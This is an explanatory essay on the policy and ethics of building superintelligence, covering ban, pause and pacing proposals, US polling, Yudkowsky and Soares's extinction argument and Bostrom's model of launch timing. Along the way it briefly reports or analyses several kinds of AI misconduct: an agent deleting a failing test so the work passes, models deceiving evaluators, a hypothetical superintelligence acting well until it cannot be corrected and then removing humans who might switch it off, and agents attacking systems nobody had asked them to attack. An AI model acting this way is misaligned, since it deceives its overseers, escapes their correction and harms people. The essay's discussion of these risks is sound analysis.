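# When it would be prudent to build superintelligence, and whether competition allows a pause

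## Superintelligence and the two questions about building it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance at almost every cognitive task. A chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else, so it does not qualify. A superintelligent system would outdo the best specialists at designing a drug, and also at finding flaws in software, arguing a legal case, planning a military campaign and running a company. No one has built such a system as of December 2026, though several leading companies say that they intend to. (The White House has used the words more loosely since September 2026, for AI in general.)

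A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. Examples include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A hospital that pays to use Claude for summarising patient notes is not a frontier developer, because it doesn't train the model.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, to get rid of a failing test. A well-aligned agent fixes the fault that the test exposed, while a badly aligned one deletes the test, which follows the instruction literally but leaves the fault in place. The damage here is small, but the fear is that a superintelligent system with the same kind of defect would pursue an unintended goal too skilfully for people to stop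 it.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. One model writes the training code and runs the experiments for its successor, which is a better researcher and does the same for the next model in less time. Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* describes a small-scale example. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Because the goal is fixed in advance, the test measures how well a model carries out research but provides little evidence of how well it chooses what to research.

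The term "recursive self-improvement" has a strict meaning and a loose one. In that June article, Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and reported that no such system existed yet. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used it for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and in that sense it had already begun. A rule against recursive self-improvement would forbid a good part of a frontier developer's daily work if it used the loose meaning, but only something nobody has yet done if it used the strict one.

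### What a careful world would permit, and what one builder should do

If every government and company could agree on a rule about superintelligence and trust each other to keep it, would that rule permit anyone to build superintelligence, given what people know now? The answer depends on how likely a disaster is, how large the benefits are, and how much waiting would improve the odds.

Without an agreement, a single company or state has to decide what to do while others go on building. It must weigh all the same considerations, as well as how far behind its rivals are, how careful they are, and whether they would stop if it did.

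A person can answer "no" to the first question and still favour building under the second. In an example with invented figures, the head of a careful company believes that superintelligence built with today's methods has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that twenty years of research would cut this to 1%. She would vote to wait under a worldwide agreement, but none exists, and she puts the risk at 20% if her less careful rival builds it first. If whoever builds it first settles the outcome, and her company has an even chance of being first, then carrying on gives a risk of 15%, the average of 10% and 20%. Closing the company raises the risk to 20%. She can therefore choose to build without contradicting her view that everyone should wait.

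But her conclusion could easily change. If her presence in the race makes both companies hurry, and this adds six percentage points to the risk from each, then carrying on means a risk of 21%, and she would do better to quit. Much of the disagreement between people who build frontier models and people who think they should not is about the size of that effect.

Anthropic has taken roughly this position. It wrote in June that an effective slowdown would probably be good, and that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argued that a pause by one company would change who is in front and accomplish much less. Its stock-market prospectus shows the competitive pressure against pausing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive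 self-improvement.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. Only the first depends on competition, so he would have reasons to build AI rather than forbid it even in a world without rivals. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible.

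Many people in the industry move quickly to the second question because they think the first is pointless. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin finds a "collective fatalism" among them, a belief that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. That may be true in the long run, but the danger may still depend on when it is invented.

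Others object that the first question leaves out a risk. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that the coordination needed to stop superintelligence would itself be dangerous. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz understands him to mean that it would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which would be worse than letting development run. Mowshowitz replies that there are other choices. Ball is at least right that anyone deciding carefully would have to weigh the dangers of enforcement along with those of the technology.

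### Ban, pause and pacing

A ban is a legal prohibition on building superintelligence that has no end date and lasts until stated conditions hold, such as the scientific consensus and public support that the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 petition, requires. Development of ordinary AI can continue. A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as all training runs above a certain size, whether or not superintelligence is near. Pacing limits how fast the most capable systems improve, but Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they need to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

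Suppose a developer plans four training runs over the next two years, each for a stronger model, and only the last could plausibly produce superintelligence. Under a ban, the first three go ahead and the fourth waits until the conditions hold, which may never happen. Under a six-month pause on large training runs, all four are delayed by six months and then go ahead, including the dangerous one. Under pacing, all four also go ahead, but with enough time between them for people to examine each model before the next run begins.

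In practice, nobody can be sure beforehand which run is the fourth, and a cautious regulator might forbid the third as well. Ball made a similar complaint about the Statement: he did not see how existing research could proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". Mowshowitz reads the same text much more narrowly, as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence.

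Pacing can also turn into a pause. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki. Under it, developers would adopt "common limits" on measured ability and promise not to cross each one until their means of understanding and monitoring AI had reached a set milestone. If the milestone is never reached, the limit holds indefinitely. Anthropic notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

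### AI ability and automated AI research in December 2026

The strongest models now often finish, on their own, software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes. AI also does a large and growing part of the work of building AI. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year, according to company figures published in September and reported in Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). It collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and worked fully autonomously on none of what the company measured. About 30,000 AI agents were busy on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time. The company's prospectus, filed in October and amended on 2 November, adds that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions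 in September. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) cites the prospectus as saying that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic warned in June that an earlier, eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

None of these figures shows that the models themselves are improving faster. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled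 out growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that help from AI itself explained much of the change. It also cautioned that the gain may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figure look larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

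A doubling over one year is consistent with both the early stages of recursive self-improvement and a large but limited gain that later levels off. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. It warned that new data might not settle the matter, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Anthropic leans towards acceleration, and tells investors in its amended prospectus that it could soon reach the drastic, AI-driven speed-up that its safety policy treats as a threshold.

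### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Musk signed it. Two months later, a one-sentence statement listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but included no particular policy proposal. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The heads of three leading developers thus acknowledged the danger more than three years before they endorsed slowing down.

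The pause letter had a poor reputation in the years after it was published, even among people worried about the same dangers. Mowshowitz, who had declined to sign it, recalls that opponents used it to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

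He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to develop itself. The second is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Martin adds causes outside the laboratories, including Anthropic's report that users had tried to get Claude's help with research relevant to biological weapons, and a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade.

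Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) describes the responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, an article for the news site Axios. Musk quoted the essay an hour after it appeared and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

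The wider debate has four main positions. Supporters of a ban want building superintelligence to be illegal until the public accepts it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Some people would accept a real risk of catastrophe, because each year of delay means deaths that more capable AI might have prevented. Advocates of pacing, most prominently Amodei, would continue building, but slowly enough for alignment research and outside checks to keep up. Opponents of any slowdown, such as the former Trump administration official David Sacks, argue that restraint would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up.

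## The case for a ban until safety can be shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of 2023, published a one-sentence petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

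Supporters of the prohibition do not all have the same long-term goal. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes Bengio on what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need" to pursue it, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls it "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, denies that the proposal is a ban "in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. If strong evidence of safety emerged, Bengio and Russell might want to lift the prohibition, while Fry and Moore might still see no reason to.

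The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has gone further than the petition by drafting an international agreement to enforce a prohibition. MIRI regards human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not halt development, and its research leaders put the chance above 90%. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely than that can still support the petition.

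### Whose scientific consensus, and about what

The scientific condition concerns whether superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just whether it could be. Even if researchers found a reliable method of alignment, they would still have to expect developers to use it, including any developer who is in a hurry and finds it expensive. Read literally, the condition requires scientists to judge companies and governments as well as engineering, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of companies or governments.

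It also leaves open how safe superintelligence must be. Bengio wants systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", through misalignment or misuse. No aircraft or medicine meets that standard, and regulators approve both once the risk is low enough. But counting how many researchers consider a risk small won't settle whether it is low enough. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 researchers, 900 put the chance of catastrophe below 1% and the other 100 put it above 50%. Nine in ten agree that the danger is small, which most people would call a broad consensus, yet the average estimate is over 5%. A government would have to decide beforehand whether to go by the majority or the average.

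Choosing the experts is also difficult, because the people who know the strongest models best work for the companies that sell them, and outsiders often see only part of the evidence, as METR did at Anthropic. When the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked Americans who should determine whether and how superhuman AI is developed, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies fourth. The condition would probably work only if a panel from outside the industry had full access to the models and agreed on an acceptable level of risk before seeing the results.

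None of this is in the petition, and critics objected to the omission. Dean Ball could not see how research would proceed under "until proven safe", and said he would have stayed silent if the text had simply said never. The writer Scott Alexander defended such general statements, arguing that people first establish that they share a concern and then work out specific plans. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He is right, but the difficulty of drafting a rule is a poor reason not to say that one is needed.

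In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

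The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Current models have deceived evaluators in tests, and they write much of the code that trains their successors. A prosecutor who read the provision broadly could therefore apply it to products on sale today, which is close to what Ball feared. Legislators could prevent this by specifying how much deception or weapons knowledge counts. The Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to act on superintelligence, but it did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

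### How to measure public consent

The institute released a poll along with the petition. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", the poll's term for superintelligence, with abilities such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks.

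Bryson Gillette's poll *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classed 64% of adults as "not bought in", meaning that they thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% were ambiguous, and 16% were "bought in", meaning that they favoured development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The much-quoted 5% are the people who chose "as quickly as possible". Based on this figure, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes the ambiguous group and the roughly 11% of adults who favoured development through normal business processes.

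Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who answered "never" and 34% who would accept development once someone had confirmed that it was safe. Only the second group supports the petition's conditional rule as written. If a demonstration of safety convinced everyone in that group and nobody else changed their mind, support for building would rise from 16% to 50%. It is unclear whether half the population would count as "strong public buy-in".

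Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. But people could support several approaches at once, and regulating AI like ordinary software was also among the three most popular. The link between knowledge and opposition is more informative. Among adults who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored low, so ignorance of the technology does not explain the opposition.

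In later polling, support for a ban depended on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The same voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, and a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Opponents of a ban can fairly cite the 21%, but the ban in that question would have stopped every system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, whereas the petition would stop only superintelligence.

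In September 2026, after the industry's own warnings, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal from Sanders and Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of the month, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control of it.

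People gave more moderate answers when pollsters asked about powerful AI in general and offered a middle course. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from late September, 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In another September survey, 64% of adults told the AP-NORC polling centre that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to make human control a priority. Together, the surveys show a stable American majority against building superintelligence now, but no majority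 for halting all AI progress.

These polls are good evidence that the public condition is unmet, but it is much less clear what would meet it. All of them are American, while a superintelligence would affect everyone, and the petition does not specify which public has to agree or whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature would count. Companies can also spend money to change public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, remembers hearing at the company that it needed to sell the public on human-level AI so that people would let the company build it. A legislature that votes after public hearings, with the scientific panel's findings available, would be harder to sway with advertising than poll respondents.

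### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the strongest case for a ban in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill every human being, though they don't claim that this would happen with every possible method. Their argument has four steps.

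The case for a ban starts with how developers make an AI model. Engineers write the program that trains the model, but they do not write the model's behaviour. The model consists of billions or trillions of numbers. The program gives it an example, compares its output with the desired one, adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model works, but no one chose the individual numbers or can tell from them why it acts as it does. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes such models as "akin to black boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares say that people grow AI like a crop rather than design it. If a model threatens a user, its developer can train it further and see whether the threats stop, but cannot look for a faulty line of code as a programmer can with ordinary software.

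Next, training selects for behaviour but does not determine the underlying goals. Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and it gave them a taste for sweet food because such food was rich in energy. Their descendants invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners, which nobody could have predicted by watching Stone Age people eat honey. In the same way, a model trained to earn high ratings from users might come to pursue the users' welfare, their approval, or some odd feature of the conversations that raters happened to like. All of these goals produce the same behaviour during training, so training cannot select among them. They lead to different behaviour once the system has new options, such as replacing its users with something easier to please.

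The third step is that most of the goals a system might end up with would be disastrous for people. Almost any large project goes better with more energy, materials and computers, some of which humans are using. Humans might also switch the system off or build a rival to it. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to remove them even if it felt no hostility. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) rejects the reply that, since nobody knows what such a system would want, a good outcome is as likely as a bad one. A burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination can still be confident that a random guess will fail.

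Finally, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Engineers usually make a complicated machine reliable by watching earlier versions fail. They can do this with weak AI systems, which they can shut down and retrain. But the first system that could defeat any attempt to correct it may fail in ways that earlier tests did not show, because all of those tests were on systems that people could still correct. A system that can plan ahead also has a reason to behave well until people can no longer correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach to repair in flight.

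The first step is hardly in dispute. The most doubtful step is from goals that developers failed to specify exactly to goals that kill everyone. Unlike evolution, which had no foresight, developers can look for bad behaviour and train against it, and their models learn from an enormous record of human thought, including thought about right and wrong. A system whose goals were slightly off might still leave people alive and well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that correcting known faults does nothing about the others, and that great power turns small differences in aims into large differences in outcome. They may be right, but this is an argument from analogy about systems that do not yet exist, and it can't support near-certainty. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the goals come out wrong, an 80% chance that wrong goals are lethal, and an 80% chance that no one corrects lethal goals in time.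 The chance of disaster is then about 51%. To get above 90% by this route, one would need to be about 97% sure of each step.

The fourth step creates a difficulty for supporters of a ban too. If tests on weaker systems reveal so little about a superintelligence, scientists might have to build one to find out whether it was safe. In that case, the ban would prohibit the only experiment that could satisfy its scientific condition. One reply is that this strengthens the case for a ban, because it would be unwise to switch on a machine if that were the only way to learn whether it would kill everyone.

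A more constructive reply is that confidence can come from understanding as well as from tests. Engineers trust a new bridge before any lorry crosses it because they understand the forces in it well enough to calculate what it will bear. On this view, scientists would reach consensus on safety when they understood how a system's goals arise from its design, and developers would have to engineer AI rather than grow it through training. Nobody knows how long that would take, or whether it is possible for anything as complex as a mind.

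Research would have to continue during a ban, so its terms matter. The agreement that MIRI drafted in November 2025 would permit secure testing of new models and narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, but it would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, according to MIRI's *Summary*. That is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Better algorithms now get more out of the same computation, so a model within the limit could be stronger than GPT-4 was. Still, if Amodei is right that models of the GPT-4 generation were too primitive for useful alignment research, a limit this low could slow the research needed to end the ban. The petition would leave stronger models legal for researchers to study, but it would also let developers work much closer to the point where models become dangerous, with less room for error in judging where that point is.

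### A weaker argument from irreversible harm and consent

A ban looks reasonable if building superintelligence carries perhaps a one in ten chance of a failure that people could not undo, and the people exposed to that risk have not agreed to it. This argument depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that the failure would be irreversible, but not on most of their other claims. It does not require that training nearly always produces the wrong goals or that nearly all wrong goals are deadly. The failure need not be extinction either, since a permanent loss of human control would be bad enough.

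Some people who work at AI companies give similar odds. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that present models posed little risk, but he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill from Sanders and Casar, arguing that superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on which. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who also supported the bill, is closer to MIRI's view and thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

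If a government permits superintelligence that turns out to be uncontrollable, it may be unable to undo the mistake, whereas it can later lift a ban that proves unnecessary, and people get the benefits late. This difference favours waiting only if people learn something while they wait. Ten years of research that left the risk at 10% would only postpone the same risk. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people would die in the meantime of diseases that more capable AI might have cured.

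The point about consent would hold even if the expected benefits outweighed the risk. A test pilot may accept a one in ten chance of dying, but she may not impose that risk on passengers who believe they are on an ordinary flight, even if she is sure they would be glad to arrive. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, makes this complaint about AI companies: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

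Consent has to mean a decision by institutions that represent the people at risk, as with nuclear power stations and aircraft routes, because requiring all eight billion people to agree would let one person block anything. The risks that governments accept in this way are ordinarily far smaller than one in ten and fall on far fewer people. A company's board has no authority to accept any level of risk on the public's behalf. A parliament can do so only for its own country, so no single national law could satisfy the argument from consent.

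This weaker argument seems sound to me as an answer to what a careful world would permit, provided that waiting can reduce the risk.

 It does not settle what one company should do while others build, and Hubinger, after all, works for a frontier developer.

A ban adopted for these reasons might never end. Officials are blamed for disasters they permit but seldom for benefits they delay, so a regulator would always find it safer to ask for another study. Some of the ban's supporters, including the 30% of Americans who answered "never", want it to last anyway. The bill from Sanders and Casar sets no conditions for lifting its prohibition. MIRI's draft provides for a review every three years, but any fundamental change would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in place.

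Supporters can reply that even a "permanent" statute lasts only until a later legislature repeals it, and that a ban that goes on too long is easier to correct than a superintelligence that escapes control. Legislators could also add a sunset clause, so that the ban would lapse after, say, ten years unless its supporters won a vote to renew it. That would depart from the petition, whose signatories want the prohibition to hold until both conditions are met.

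## The case that waiting also costs lives

A ban on superintelligence would do nothing for people dying of cancer, heart disease or old age. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what its makers intended might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people alive today could therefore have good reason to accept a high risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, though at different times and of different causes.

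Bostrom compares the choice to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. He thinks this fits better than Russian roulette, the comparison opponents often use, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette walks away in good health. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation may kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. Her decision depends on how dangerous the operation is, how long she would live without it, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available next year.

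The paper counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future. On that view, extinction is much worse than eight billion deaths because it also prevents every later generation. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for another time. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström finds this choice very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, since his earlier work on the vast number of possible future people helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

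### Building now or never

Suppose that a government must either launch superintelligence today or forbid it for ever. Let *p* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Let *L₀* be the average number of years that people now alive have left without superintelligence, and *L₁* the number they would have after a successful launch. Launching gives them *L₁* years with probability 1 − *p* and no years with probability *p*, so on average they can expect (1 − *p*) × *L₁*. Launching therefore gives them more life if

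(1 − *p*) × *L₁* > *L₀*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *L₀*/*L₁*.

Bostrom puts *L₀* at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is in the early thirties. For *L₁* he assumes that medicine after a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and someone who always faced that risk would live about 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even with a 50% chance of extinction, people could expect to live another 700 years on average, instead of 40.

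The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. It would be 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Bostrom does not advise anyone to take a 97% risk, even on his own assumptions. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that calling that risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because the calculation shows only that average life expectancy goes up. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than a certain 40, but hardly anyone would give up the 40 years for it.

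### When another year of waiting is worth it

Most people who want a ban would accept superintelligence once it was safe, so it is more useful to compare launching now with launching later. A year's delay gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die before they can benefit.

Let *d* be the share of people who die during the year, and *f* how much a year of research lowers the risk. If the launch happens now, each person has a 1 − *p* chance of reaching the long life that follows. If it happens in a year, the chance is (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p* + *f*), because the person has to survive both the year and the launch. As a rule of thumb, waiting another year is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who die in that year. The exact condition is slightly easier to meet, because the people who die during the delay would have had only a chance of a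 long life.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If a year of safety research would lower it to 18%, people now alive gain by waiting, because two percentage points is more than 0.75. If slower research would lower it only to 19.8%, they lose by waiting.

Bostrom works this out for many combinations of starting risk and speed of research. He measures progress as a proportion of the remaining risk, so that progress of 10% a year takes a 20% risk to 18%, then to 16.2%, and so on. These are the delays that give people now alive the most years of life:

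| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

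(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A LessWrong commenter who reran the calculation found the slip.)

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are usually also short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Waits are long when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real.

The pattern follows from a formula in the paper's appendix. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m₁* the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which research shrinks the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*). That threshold is about 19% if research shrinks the risk by 10% a year, and 69% if it shrinks the risk by 1% a year. In the slower case, if the risk starts below 69%, the best choice is to launch at once.

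These results assume too high a death rate in the near term. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that one in forty (2.5%) die every year from the start, which is more than three times the real rate. Over a fifth of the people now alive would then die within ten years, whereas about 7% would at today's rate. This simplification does no harm when the choice is between now and never, because only the average matters there. But it distorts the choice between now and later by overstating how many people die during a short delay.

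With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, using 0.75% instead of 2.5% in the formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, which shortens the best wait to around ten years. By then the risk would be below 7%. So even someone who cares only about the lifespans of people now alive could favour a ban of about a decade if safety research advanced at that speed.

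### Impatience, better lives and the worse off

Bostrom then adds other things that people might care about, starting with discounting, which means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts for about half as much as a year now. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. In the choice between now and never, the break-even risk drops from 97% to about 44%.

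He next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today. This favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point. Even if life afterwards were 10,000 times better and people cared about little except reaching it, they would still wait if waiting improved their chances enough. A large gap in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, which then favours an earlier launch because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon.

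The last addition is that extra years may be worth less and less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom uses a standard formula from economics, with a strength typical of health research, under which doubling a person's discounted years makes them only about two-thirds more valuable. This makes people more cautious. Three of his cases show how far the best delay moves as he adds each assumption to the ones before it:

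| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch now |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years | launch now |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the final version of the middle case, the launch happens when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%. This result depends heavily on the assumed quality of life after the launch, which nobody can measure because the event has no precedent. The same assumption also weakens the correction for the real death rate. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, that correction delays the best launch date in the first case by about two and a half years instead of ten.

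All these figures are for the world's population as a whole, but the best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart failure gains from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose if it goes wrong. Many ethicists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom concludes that this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier date.

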